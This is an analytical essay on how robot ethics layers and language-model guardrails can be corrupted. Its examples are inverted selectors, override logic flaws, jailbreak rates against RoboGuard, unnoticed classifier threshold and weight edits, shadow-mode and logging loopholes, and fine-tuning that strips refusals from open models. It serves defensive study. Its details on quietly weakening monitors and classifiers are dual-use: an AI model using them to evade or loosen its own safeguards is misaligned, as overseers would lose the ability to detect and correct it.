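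Cave and colleagues nevertheless take the warning seriously. They write that if the technique that makes a machine ethical is easy to corrupt, this would be a "severe counter-weight" to the reasons for using it. They also point to a danger that the shell game did not include. A corrupted machine that can give convincing moral explanations could use them to persuade people to accept the harm it does.

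Whether an altered ethics layer makes a hacked robot more dangerous depends on what else the robot contains. A driverless car must already detect pedestrians and predict their movements to avoid them. Its planner may also penalize collisions heavily, and reversing that penalty would make the car seek collisions, even if no part of it was described as ethical. "Uniquely vulnerable" is therefore too strong for such a car. The phrase fits a simple care robot better, because its ethics layer may be the only part that predicts what will upset or injure a person.

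The harm an altered evaluator can do also depends on what an intruder can edit. An intruder who can replace all of a car's software can write a program that steers at people, so the ethics layer saves them little work. But an intruder who can change only a settings file gains much more if that file contains a few readable rules that control everything the robot does. Vanderelst and Winfield have such a case in mind when they imagine ethical rules in a format that users can open and edit. Their argument is strongest when access is narrow and the rules control much of the robot's behavior, and a designer can change both the access and the rules' reach.

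### Easier to inspect, if somebody does

A separate evaluator gives engineers one small component to examine. Nallur describes how Dennis and colleagues used model checking to check the plans of an autonomous aircraft. Model checking builds a mathematical model of a system and its surroundings, then tests whether every possible action meets given criteria. They verified that the aircraft would always choose a plan that violated no ethical concerns or, if it had to violate some, as few as possible. Nallur objects that the method assumes a single context that the designers have foreseen. The proof also applies only to the version the engineers checked, so they have to repeat it after every edit.

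A much simpler test would reveal an inverted selector. After each change, an engineer could give the selector the hospital robot's five actions and check whether it picks the service corridor. Detecting retargeting takes more thought, because a retargeted selector passes that test. The engineer has to include cases where the patient's interests conflict with those of the hospital, the manufacturer or the robot.

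This reply to Winfield assumes that somebody does the inspection. Ziegler and colleagues knew where their reward formula was, and they would have caught the error if they had looked at a few samples during training.

### The cost of leaving ethics out

The remaining reply is that robots without ethics also do harm, though less dramatically. Cave and colleagues help identify where this matters. Cash machines, factory robots and driverless metro trains work acceptably with fixed safety rules. If an automated factory only has to shut down whenever a person enters, recognising the person may be difficult, but the response is simple. Ethical reasoning becomes useful when designers can neither write one complete rule nor list every situation in advance. A care robot, for example, may have to weigh a patient's health against her right to refuse medicine, and the right answer depends on the patient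 and the drug.

In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Poulsen, Byford and colleagues each defend research on artificial moral agents against van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who questioned the usual reasons for building them in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). Adam Poulsen argues that a care robot with no grasp of a person's values may fail to notice that she needs company. He would let robots make ethical decisions only in situations fixed beforehand, and he would not let surgical robots make them, because that could interrupt an operation. Susan and Michael Anderson point out that engineers are already building autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically. They would keep a human in charge where people disagree about what is right.

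Winfield, one of the co-authors, values the research as a way to learn what moral behaviour requires, but remains sceptical about using such machines in the real world. His co-authors' examples come mostly from care, while his warning is about safety-critical robots such as cars, so they disagree less than it first appears. Cave and colleagues also consider rules that would restrict automated moral reasoning to low-risk uses if its dangers prove unmanageable. Care robots are hard to classify as low-risk or high-risk, since a robot that reminds people to take their pills can also cause them to miss a dose.

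A designer could reduce the risk and keep some of the benefit by choosing a filter over a selector, because an inverted filter can only pass actions the planner proposes. But a filter can't make a robot come to the rescue, as the robot in Winfield's early trials did, unless the planner has already proposed the rescue.

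## Locks and overrides for a robot's rules

In his 2018 post, Winfield proposes protections against people who might corrupt a robot's ethics. He sees no technical remedy against a manufacturer that builds in unethical behaviour, and relies instead on ethical standards for robots and the company's fear of exposure. To keep users and support engineers from choosing harmful settings, he would hard-code the rules into the program and give nobody outside the company a way to adjust them. To protect the rules from intruders, he suggests encrypting them or making the robot authenticate them with a secure server.

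Hard-coding takes edit access away from the care home but leaves it with the manufacturer, and Winfield offers no technical protection against misuse by the manufacturer. If a rule is wrong for a particular patient, the care home must wait for the manufacturer to send an update, and the update channel is also a way to change the rules. In the shell game, a programmer could change the decisive line in a moment even though it was already part of the program.

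Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. An intruder who can't read the rules will find it hard to make a precise change, such as reversing one sign. But the robot has to read its own rules, so it must store or fetch the key, and an intruder who controls the robot can get the key the same way. A digital signature works better because the robot needs only the public key, which can check a signature but can't sign new rules, and the manufacturer can keep the secret key off the robot.

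Winfield doesn't describe the server check in detail. In a simple version, the robot would send the server a hash of its rules, and the server would compare it with the hash of the approved version. This would catch a support engineer's mistake or a careless intruder. But an intruder who also controlled the program that computes the hash could send the approved hash instead.

### Failing closed and failing open

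In the 2016 preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield write that a failed authentication would disable the robot. This design fails closed, which means that a fault stops the guarded system. In the 2018 post, a failed authentication disables only the ethics, so the design fails open and the robot keeps running without its evaluator. Neither text explains the change.

Failing open makes some sense if an altered evaluator can be worse than none. The hospital robot drove into the patient when its selector was inverted, but only squeezed past when it had no evaluator. But a check can also fail because the WiFi has dropped out or the server is down for maintenance, and a robot that fails open then runs without an evaluator that nobody has altered. An intruder can therefore remove the robot's ethics by blocking the connection, without touching the rules. If the robot fails closed, the same intruder can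 stop it by blocking the connection, or stop a whole fleet by blocking the server.

A designer could also let the robot keep using the suspect rules while it alerts a person. In the hospital example with the service corridor closed, the intact selector's choice had a harm score of 1, the unguarded robot's 6 and the inverted selector's 10. If p is the probability that a failed check really means someone has inverted the rules, the expected harm of keeping them is

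(1 − p) × 1 + p × 10 = 1 + 9p

which is below 6 as long as p is less than about 0.56. If most failures come from dropped connections, switching the ethics off is the worse choice. With the service corridor open, however, the unguarded robot does no harm at all, and keeping the suspect rules only adds risk.

Stopping may do less harm than either, but some machines cannot simply stop. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, rates recovery from a failure as trivial for wheeled robots, which can stand where they are, and complex for four-legged ones, which have to keep their balance. For drones the rating is "impossible", because they would probably crash. A four-legged robot corrects its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, and a delay of 50 milliseconds on a staircase can make it miss a step and fall. At 3 m/s a 50 kg robot carries

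½ × 50 × 3² = 225 joules

of kinetic energy, enough to injure someone severely. Sabouri cautions that few studies have tested four-legged robots directly, so much of the survey's evidence comes from cars, drones and industrial robots.

For such machines, failing closed has to mean moving to a safe state the designer has prepared. The ethics layer in the shell game ran about once a second, far too slowly to control balance. If a layer like that failed, a faster controller could keep the robot upright, lower it to the floor and refuse new tasks until somebody had checked the rules. A car might pull over, and a drone might land. An intruder who can edit the program for these manoeuvres can make the fault response dangerous, so that program needs the same protection as the evaluator.

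### Arkin's governor and responsibility advisor

The ethical governor that Ronald Arkin's laboratory designed for autonomous weapons has an easier safe state, holding fire. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, a 2009 technical report by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, adds a component called the responsibility advisor. It controls who may start a mission and who may override the governor, and records who has accepted responsibility.

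The governor keeps its constraint set in two stores. Long-term memory holds the prohibitions that come from the laws of war and apply to every mission. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for one mission, including obligations to attack certain kinds of target. Arkin and colleagues don't think it is enough for an attack to be permissible. The governor allows lethal force only if

no prohibition applies, and at least one obligation applies

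The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and an obligation covers the target. If someone deletes all the obligations, the robot never fires, so that list fails closed. The list of prohibitions fails open, because without it the robot may fire at anything that an obligation covers. The designers required two people to approve any change to long-term memory, which stores the prohibitions from the laws of war.

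Before a mission, the advisor takes the operator through five steps. The operator first enters their name, military ID number and latest training date, which a server checks. The operator then chooses a mission that a commander has approved. The advisor shows the mission's obligations in plain language, one at a time, with news reports of related cases, and the operator must accept each one before seeing the next. The advisor then does the same with any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the constraints to the governor.

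The step that compares training dates also works as a simple form of change control. An operator who trained in March learns that someone changed a prohibition in May, and can ask why before the robot leaves. But the advisor won't show a change if an intruder bypasses the proper channel and leaves the prohibition's date as it was. The architecture also included a component that could adjust the constraints after a mission, based on experience. Arkin and colleagues would allow no such change during a mission, and the advisor would explain every change to the operator before the next mission.

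Accepting rules one by one may become automatic. An operator who flies fifty missions with twelve obligations each will accept 600 statements, and probably won't read the last ones as carefully as the first. The record then shows who took responsibility, but not whether that person understood the rule.

Arkin and colleagues also assign responsibility to the person who writes the rules of engagement and the person who translates them into a form the machine can use, because a mistake by either can get someone killed. A developer who adds a constraint must accept responsibility for its wording and ethical appropriateness before anyone uses it in the field. If the same rule had applied in the Bristol laboratory, a named person would have been responsible for the minus sign.

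### Two keys to fire, one to stop

An override temporarily sets aside the governor's decision without changing the rules. Arkin and colleagues require two authorised people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior, to permit force that the governor has forbidden. Each must send a separate validated message, in the right order, and neither message may originate in the robot. The screen lists and explains every prohibition the attack would violate, and the operator must acknowledge each one. A single operator can immediately stop the robot from firing, using the console, without reading any explanation first.

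The second key offers less protection than it seems to, because an operator and their immediate superior don't decide independently. If two people each wrongly approved one request in a hundred, and did so independently, both would wrongly approve only one in 10,000. But a lieutenant whose captain wants to fire is likely to turn the key as well. Two officers from separate chains of command would be a better check on each other.

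When an override permits force, the system automatically notifies higher authorities, and Arkin and colleagues would have it also notify military lawyers and international authorities. An operator who knows that a lawyer will read about the shot within minutes may reconsider, though the notice can't prevent the shot. The governor also keeps checking its constraints during an override. If a shot would violate one, the governor shows a warning, and the operator has to pull the trigger a second time.

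If someone deletes a prohibition instead of overriding it, the governor can no longer warn that an action breaks it, and the rule is still missing on the next mission. A system without an override can therefore be less safe than one with a strict override, if people who want a single exception get it by changing the rules permanently. Arkin and colleagues nevertheless think it may be wise to leave out the override that permits force, so that the system can err only by not firing.

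They set out the effect of an override in a table of four rows.

| Governor's verdict | Operator's override | Final permission | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire | Nobody has overridden the governor |
| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire | The operator orders fire against the governor's advice |
| Fire | No | Can fire | The system is obliged to fire |
| Fire | Yes | Cannot fire | The operator cancels the permission |

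This is an exclusive OR, a logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true:

final permission = g XOR o

Here g is true if the governor permits firing, and o is true if an override is active. The same override signal means "fire" or "do not fire", depending on whether the governor permits firing.

Arkin and colleagues do not discuss what happens if the governor changes its verdict while an override is active, but the table determines the result. Suppose the governor permits an attack on a convoy, and the operator has doubts and overrides the governor to stop it. An ambulance then drives up beside the convoy, and the governor withdraws its permission. Neither the operator nor the governor now permits the attack, but g is false and o is still true, so the table yields "can fire". One person's override to stop the attack now acts as an order to fire, even though such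 an order is supposed to require two people.

Their text points to a safer program. It requires two keys for any override that permits force, and it describes a stop as setting the permission directly to false. A programmer who followed that description and kept the stop in force would avoid the fault, while one who copied the table into code would not. The surest remedy is to give the two commands separate inputs. If s means that somebody has pressed stop, and p means that two people have authorised force, then

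final permission = (g or p) and not s

| Event | Exclusive OR | Separate inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The governor permits the attack | Can fire | Can fire |
| The operator stops it | Cannot fire | Cannot fire |
| The ambulance arrives and the governor withdraws permission | Can fire | Cannot fire |

With separate inputs, an active stop always takes precedence, whatever the governor decides later. If the designer follows the advice to leave out the permitting override, p, the formula becomes "g and not s". If p stays, it should expire quickly, because two officers' approval of one shot does not cover the next.

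A hospital could use the same asymmetry for its delivery robot. Any nurse could stop the robot, but two people would have to approve before it could squeeze past a patient. This rule works only if stopping is safe and causes little disruption, so the stop button for a drone in the air would have to trigger a landing.

Arkin and colleagues' experiment was very small, and they had built only part of the advisor, inside a program for planning robot missions. An experimenter acted as an inexperienced user in two scenarios. In one, enemy fighters had gathered in a cemetery, where the laws of war protected them from attack. The other re-enacted video footage in which a helicopter crew shot three men and then received an order to kill the one who was wounded. The advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions in both cases. Arkin and colleagues report no test of the two-key rule, the stop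 or the table. They were still running experiments on whether people who use the advisor follow the laws of war more closely than people who don't.

### Proofs about the rules as written

No one can tell from locks and override rules whether the robot's rules work as intended. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied model checking to the Bristol consequence engine. Their tool works on Java and could not check the original, a Python program that ran on small wheeled robots, so they rewrote the engine in a simple language of their own.

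The new engine first predicts what each action will do to each party and gives every bad outcome a severity, such as 10 for falling into a hole and 4 for a collision. A list of priorities puts humans before the robot, so the engine keeps only the actions that are least bad for the humans and then, from those, the ones least bad for the robot.

Dennis and colleagues first tested it in a simulated world of 25 squares with a hole in the middle, one robot and two humans who might walk into the hole. They proved that the robot always reached its destination. They couldn't prove that both humans would always avoid the hole, because it sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. In the simulation, one human never fell, while the other fell with a probability of about 72%. With the physical robots, the rescuer had saved at least one of the two "humans" in about 58% of runs and both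 in 9%.

They then checked the engine alone, without the simulated world. It had to choose among four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes, for a total of 2¹⁶ or 65,536 cases. In every case, the engine chose an action that put a human in the hole only if all the other actions did so too. This result is stronger than a test on the hospital robot's five actions because it covers every case in the model.

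Suppose someone swaps two words in the list of priorities, putting the robot before the humans. If one available action drops the human into the hole and the other drops the robot, the edited engine will drop the human, which the proof had ruled out. Running the model checker again would reveal this. Without that check, the robot runs the new program with a proof that covers only the old one. An editor who also rewrites the property being checked to say that the robot comes first will get a valid proof of the wrong priorities. Dennis and colleagues state that their language assumes somebody else has already chosen suitable priorities.

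To benefit from such a proof, a manufacturer therefore has to protect the list of properties as carefully as the program, and compare hashes to confirm that the program on the robot is the one the checker examined.

### An interpreter shielded from its users

Dennis and colleagues' engine depends on someone listing the bad outcomes in advance. RoboGuard starts from rules in ordinary language and uses a language model to work out what they require in a particular place. Ravichandran and colleagues gave it three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. The language model reads these rules with a description of the robot and its current map of rooms, objects and people, then writes precise constraints, such as a ban on driving to the spot where a person is standing. A conventional program checks the robot's plan against the constraints.

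The guardrail protects the robot because users talk only to the planner, so a jailbreak in a user's request never reaches the model that interprets the rules. The most effective attack prompts prepared against the unguarded robot still succeeded in 2.3% of attempts. The rate rose to 5.2% when the attacking program could also read the internal state of the guardrail and the map while it searched for a better prompt.

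The attacker in that last test could read everything but couldn't change it, so the 5.2% figure reflects the value of inside knowledge rather than edit access. Ravichandran and colleagues came closer to testing an edit in another experiment, where they changed how the interpreting model worked and measured how often attacks succeeded in a simulated office building. Their purpose was to find out which parts of their design mattered.

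| Setting of the interpreting model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Original | 4.3% |
| More randomness in its choice of words | 4.3% |
| No step-by-step reasoning | 12.8% |
| Both changes | 25.7% |

An engineer might make either change for ordinary reasons, such as cutting out the reasoning to save computing time. Someone who tested the extra randomness alone would conclude it was harmless, but it doubled the failure rate once the reasoning was removed. These edits don't change the three rules, and the proof about the final stage still holds, but the interpreting model wrote worse constraints for that stage to enforce.

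An intruder could also remove a constraint without changing any rules, by deleting people from the robot's map. In one demonstration, a user told the robot to find a person and drive into them. RoboGuard wrote no constraint at first, because the map contained no people, but it wrote one as soon as the robot found somebody. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised map would make the robot unsafe. Shielding the interpreting model from prompts also cannot help if someone has altered the model itself. Researchers at Binghamton University altered a robot's planning model in an experiment described in 24tv.ua's *Инженеры смогли обмануть робота так, чтобы тот отрезал пальцы пользователя*.

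### Locks on commercial robots

Encryption, server checks and stop buttons all run on ordinary computers, and recent findings on commercial robots give some idea of how secure such protections are. None of these findings concerns an ethics layer, but an intruder with full control of a robot's computer could edit any evaluator stored there, or bypass it by sending commands directly to the motors.

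According to *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), two layers of encryption protect the software configuration of the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. The researchers recovered a fixed key that opened one layer, but the other, which is tied to the individual robot's hardware, withstood more than 500 attempts. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) call the G1's security architecture the most mature they have seen in commercial robotics, so other robots may well do worse. However, encryption against outsiders does not protect an owner from the company that holds the keys. The same researchers found that the robot sent sensor and status data to remote servers every five minutes without notifying its operator.

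A stolen key may open one robot or many, depending on how the manufacturer distributes its keys. Sabouri contrasts Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, which has separate keys for each machine, with Unitree robots, in which researchers have found credentials that work across a whole fleet. Such a credential would give an intruder the kind of access Winfield feared for driverless cars.

A server can create the same danger if it doesn't check who is making a request. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the researcher Olivier Laflamme gained full control of the computer that moves a G1 EDU, a separately sold version of the robot. Unitree's cloud service accepted requests for a robot's secret key from any valid customer account, without checking that the customer owned the robot. Unitree fixed this in July 2026.

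In February 2026, an engineer trying to steer his own DJI vacuum cleaner with a games controller found that he could control about 6,700 of them worldwide. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* attributes this to poor access controls on the company's servers. Winfield's secure server would need better access controls, because whoever controls it could approve altered rules for every robot that relies on it.

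Stop commands also need protection from tampering. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, published three serious flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use. *CVE-2026-12989* (INCIBE, 2026) reports that anyone on the robot's internal WiFi network could steer it and send it operating commands, including the emergency stop, without logging in. *CVE-2026-12991* (INCIBE, 2026) reports that an attacker on the local network could disconnect the real operator and keep them from regaining control. Arkin's rule that one person can always stop the machine does little good if that person's command never arrives. A stop button on the robot's body would still work without the network, if someone could safely reach it.

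Manufacturers don't always fix such flaws quickly or confirm the fix. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that INCIBE knew of no fix for the Vision 60. In September 2026, Unitree released new software for the G1 that reportedly blocks Laflamme's method, though he had not checked it. The same article describes a new public database with 255 records of robot flaws. An attacker could exploit 65.5% of them over a network without logging in, and only 49.8% had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% for AI software. The database's compilers judged that 81 of the 255 could seriously endanger people. The database covers only published flaws, so it can't show what share of robots is vulnerable.

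## Where a language model guardrail can be edited

A language model's guardrail consists of several programs, often on the servers of more than one company, and different people can edit different parts. A robot's ethics layer, by contrast, usually sits in one machine, so an intruder who controls the machine controls the layer. For example, a farm-supply shop might run a support chatbot on a model it rents from an AI company. A customer types, "Can I store these two pesticides in the same shed? Please e-mail me the safety sheets." The question is harmless, but it concerns toxic chemicals, so the guardrail's verdict depends on the details of its settings.

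### One request from start to finish

Routing software receives the message first. It looks up the shop's account and selects which model will answer and which checks apply. An input classifier scores the message, and if the score is below the threshold, the model starts writing. An output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. The model then proposes a tool call to send the e-mail, and another check compares the address and attachments with the shop's rules. A log stores the message, the scores and the verdicts.

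Few real systems have exactly these parts. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes classifiers on the inputs and outputs of Claude Opus 4, which at first targeted only biological weapons. Cunningham and colleagues later replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question, because some harmful answers look innocent on their own. The first stage of their final design is a linear probe, a small formula that takes little compute and is applied to the numbers the guarded model computes internally while it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes similar layers for GPT-6 Astra, the company's 2026 flagship, with refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and detection after the fact.

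The next table shows a plausible division of edit access for the shop's chatbot.

| Step | Possible edit | Who can usually make it | Effect | Would users notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Mark an account as exempt | The AI company's account staff | Some checks no longer block that account's requests | Only users of that account, who get fewer refusals |
| Input classifier | Reword the policy or raise the threshold | The AI company's safety team, or the shop if it runs its own classifier | More harmful questions reach the model | Rarely |
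| Model | Replace it with a newer version | The AI company's engineers | The model refuses different things | Perhaps, from a change in style |
| Output classifier | Change how it combines scores | The AI company's safety team | More harmful answers get through, or harmless ones stop halfway | Only if answers stop |
| Tool-call check | Allow a new address or tool | The shop's developers | The model can send data to new places | Rarely |
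| Log | Store less, or for a shorter time | Administrators at either company | Later reviews miss more | No |

Replacing the model can disrupt a guardrail even if nobody opens the guardrail's files. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and a different model computes different ones. If an engineer upgrades the model without retraining the probe, the probe's scores may become meaningless.

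Users tend to report a guardrail's errors only when it blocks a harmless request. A customer whose pesticide question is blocked may complain to the shop, but someone who wanted a harmful answer and got it has no reason to report it.

### The policy as text

Some guard models read their rules as ordinary text each time they classify something. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) introduces two such models, which anyone can download. The operator puts a written policy in the system message, the standing instructions that come before the content to be classified. The model reasons about the policy and then outputs a label. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy of 400 to 600 tokens (words or parts of words), with definitions, criteria, and borderline examples. A new policy takes effect immediately, without retraining.

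The guide contrasts this with models such as Meta's Llama Guard, which come with built-in definitions and a fixed set of categories. But Llama Guard also receives its categories as text, so an operator can remove one without changing the weights.

Suppose the shop's policy forbids "instructions for making a toxic gas, complete or partial". Deleting "or partial" takes no programming skill and looks like tidying up, but a user could then collect the instructions one part at a time. Even an adverb may matter, because the guide warns policy writers against words such as "generally" and "usually", which can confuse the model. The guide also suggests testing alternative policies side by side on live traffic. In a company that does this, two customers can get different verdicts on the same question on the same day, so an unapproved wording would not stand out. A digital signature on each approved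 text would help to expose it.

The same system message also sets the model's reasoning effort to low, medium or high. An engineer might choose low to save money, but the RoboGuard experiment showed that less reasoning can weaken a guardrail.

Another program then has to turn the printed label into a decision. OpenAI's general template uses 1 for a violation and 0 for safe content, while its policies for teenagers use INVALID and VALID. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes software that asks for VIOLATION or SAFE and converts the reply into a field called "valid". A programmer who read 1 as "valid" would invert the filter without changing the approved policy or weights. The program also needs a rule for replies that contain no recognisable label. If it lets the content through in those cases, the guardrail fails open whenever the guard model produces nonsense.

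### A threshold edit that looks like tuning

Suppose the shop's input classifier has scored twenty requests about chemicals, ten of them harmful and ten harmless. The scores are invented.

| Requests | Scores |
|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.86, 0.79, 0.72, 0.64, 0.58, 0.53, 0.31 |
| Harmless | 0.57, 0.52, 0.38, 0.27, 0.19, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 |

Two possible thresholds give these results.

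| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0.50 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| t = 0.60 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The pesticide question might be the harmless request that scored 0.52. An engineer who raises t to 0.60 can truthfully write in the change record that a small adjustment removed all false alarms in the test. The record would be the same whether the engineer wanted to resolve complaints or to let through the harmful requests that scored 0.53 and 0.58.

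The edit looks even better in live traffic. Suppose the chatbot gets 5,000 harmless questions about chemicals a day and 100 harmful ones, with the same spread of scores. Raising the threshold cuts false alarms from 1,000 a day to none and raises misses from 10 to 30. The shop's manager sees the complaints stop and probably never hears of the 20 extra misses. Pressure to reduce false alarms is normal. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned customers that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate work by mistake.

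A falling refusal rate can also be a sign of progress. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, refusals on live traffic fell from 0.073% to 0.038%, and testers found fewer serious vulnerabilities, down from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts. But someone could get the same drop in refusals by raising the old classifier's threshold, so a graph of refusals alone isn't enough to tell whether the classifier was improved or loosened.

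Rerunning a fixed set of known harmful requests after every change would distinguish them. In the example, seven requests would be blocked instead of nine. Human testers are much less likely to detect a change of this size. They found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on Cunningham and colleagues' final system. If an edit doubled the underlying rate, the same effort would find two on average, and the difference between one and two could easily be chance.

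The threshold may be calculated from other settings. Cunningham and colleagues derived theirs from a target refusal rate on WildChat. An engineer who changes the target from 0.1% to 0.05%, or replaces WildChat with another dataset, moves the threshold indirectly. A reviewer who looks only for edits to the threshold t could miss the change.

### How several scores become one verdict

When a guardrail has several classifiers, a formula combines their scores. Cunningham and colleagues do this with logits. If a classifier gives a probability p that an exchange is harmful, its logit is

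z = ln(p/(1 − p))

which is 0 at p = 0.5 and grows as the classifier becomes more certain of harm. For an exchange that reaches the larger classifier, the final logit is

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Suppose the probe outputs 0.5 and the classifier outputs 2. The final logit is 1.175, a probability of 0.76, and a filter with a threshold of 0.7 blocks the exchange. If someone changes the two weights to 0.9 and 0.1, the final logit drops to 0.65, a probability of 0.66, and the filter allows the exchange. The probe and the classifier are unchanged, so testing each one separately would not reveal the edit.

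Simpler systems combine classifiers with "or" or "and", so an edit can be as small as changing one word. Suppose two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful requests, and their mistakes are independent. A filter that blocks whatever either one flags misses 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Changing the rule to block only what both flag raises that to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Real classifiers tend to fail on the same requests, which brings both figures closer to 10%. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the larger classifier made more independent mistakes than two ordinary classifiers did, which is why combining them worked well. That independence also makes the choice of combining rule matter more.

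The probe has its own threshold, which determines which exchanges are sent to the larger classifier. The larger classifier accounts for nearly all of the two-stage system's cost, so sending it half as much traffic would nearly halve the bill. An engineer could raise the probe's threshold to save money without changing the larger classifier or its settings, but more harmful exchanges would then never reach that classifier. OpenAI's guide recommends a similar arrangement for gpt-oss-safeguard, with small classifiers determining what is sent to the slower model.

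Even the constant that smooths the probe's scores matters. The probe produces a new logit z for every token, and the system keeps a moving average so that one odd token doesn't stop an answer:

m_new = αz + (1 − α)m_old

With a larger α, the average follows recent tokens more closely. As an invented example, suppose the logit is −4 throughout a harmless answer and jumps to +4 for a harmful passage of 16 tokens. With α = 0.12, the average reaches about 3.0 by the end of the passage, above the 0 that corresponds to a probability of 0.5. With α = 0.02, it reaches −1.8, and a filter with its threshold at 0.5 lets the passage through. Any system that averages over tokens has such a constant, and few people outside the team that trained the probe would recognise it as a safety setting.

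### Exemptions, trial runs and logs

Companies also openly relax guardrails for customers they trust. A laboratory that develops vaccines, for example, may need answers that a filter would block for everyone else. Anthropic exempts some customers from certain classifier actions after checking that the organisation is legitimate, meets basic security standards and has followed the usage policy. It continues to monitor them and can turn the classifiers back on. OpenAI has made a similar distinction with Astra, giving only a small group of testers its most advanced cybersecurity features, according to Axios.

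An exemption is like an override, but it covers every request from the customer until someone withdraws it. If 200 laboratory employees share one exempt account, the exemption covers all 200 and anyone who steals one of their passwords. The list of exempt accounts therefore needs as much protection as the threshold. The people who edit the list may work in sales or support and never see the classifier.

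A trial setting can also disable a guardrail. Before relying on a new classifier, engineers often run it in shadow mode, where it scores live traffic but blocks nothing. Cunningham and colleagues tested their final system this way for a month from December 2025. If an engineer forgets to end the trial, or someone quietly returns the classifier to shadow mode, the log still records scores and flags. The refusal graph may also look normal if it counts flags instead of blocked answers.

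Anthropic also runs slower, more accurate monitors on stored conversations to estimate how often its live classifiers miss something or block legitimate work. Privacy and retention rules limit what it stores, so an edit to those rules changes what the monitors can find. For example, if an administrator cuts storage from 30 days to 7, perhaps for good privacy reasons, a monitor that runs every two weeks misses half the traffic.

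### Guardrails on a server and guardrails in a download

Everyone described so far who can edit the guardrail works for the AI company or the shop. The shop's customers can send messages but can't reach the classifier's files, which is the main security advantage of running a guardrail on the provider's own servers. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the company's first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, so losing the guardrail can matter a great deal. The disadvantage of provider hosting is that the shop can't inspect the classifier either, so it may have no way to find out if the provider weakens the classifier.

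Anyone who downloads a guardrail can edit every part of it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger of the two gpt-oss-safeguard models fits on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor, so even a small company can run its own copy. The company can read the weights, retrain them, rewrite the policy or delete the model without affecting anyone else's copy.

A downloaded guardrail can still protect a shop that wants one, because the shop's customers can't edit it. But it can't restrain someone who downloads an open language model to get harmful instructions, because they can run the model without a guardrail. Many researchers therefore try to build the safeguard into the model's own weights, where someone who downloads the model can't just leave it out.

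### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting its weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. Tamper-resistant training tries to produce weights that keep refusing after somebody has modified them. If θ stands for the released weights, m for one modification and M for the set of modifications that the defence is meant to withstand, the aim is to

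minimise over θ: max H(m(θ)), over all m in M, while U(θ) ≥ u

H measures how harmful the modified model's answers are, U measures how useful the released model is, and u is the least usefulness the developer will accept. The task is hard because the maximum counts only the worst result. A model that withstands 99 modifications and fails against the hundredth gets the same value as one that fails against all of them, if the harm is equally bad. Developers can't try every modification during training, so methods such as TAR, which Che and colleagues also tested, simulate some of them and rely on the protection carrying over to the rest.

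*TAMPERBENCH* (Saad Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested tampering on 21 open models of up to eight billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. Each model underwent nine types of modification. Two retrained it on harmless data, six used harmful examples in different ways, and one altered its internal numbers while it ran. For each model and modification, a search program tried 40 settings and kept the one that did the most harm.

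A modification counted only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than a tenth of its original value. Without this condition, the search could choose a model that complied with every request but could no longer give useful answers. For example, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18% when the search did not account for usefulness.

A grading program scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Under the worst modification, all 21 models scored above 0.74. The undefended models with seven or eight billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In shorter trials, two larger models with 32 and 70 billion weights scored 0.88 and 0.93, so size offered no protection.

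The TAR model was the best of the five defended versions, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But its MMLU-Pro score was only about 0.18 before any tampering, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of this gap came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

Saad Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three base models themselves, producing another 21 defended models. None of the defences withstood the full set of modifications while keeping the model useful. The results depended heavily on which modifications M contained. With a weakened form of retraining, limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. At full strength, the same type of retraining still brought the harmfulness of every defended model in that comparison to at least 0.82. A developer who reported only the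 weak test could truthfully claim a large improvement. A review cited in the study found a similar gap, with developers of defences often reporting resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred.

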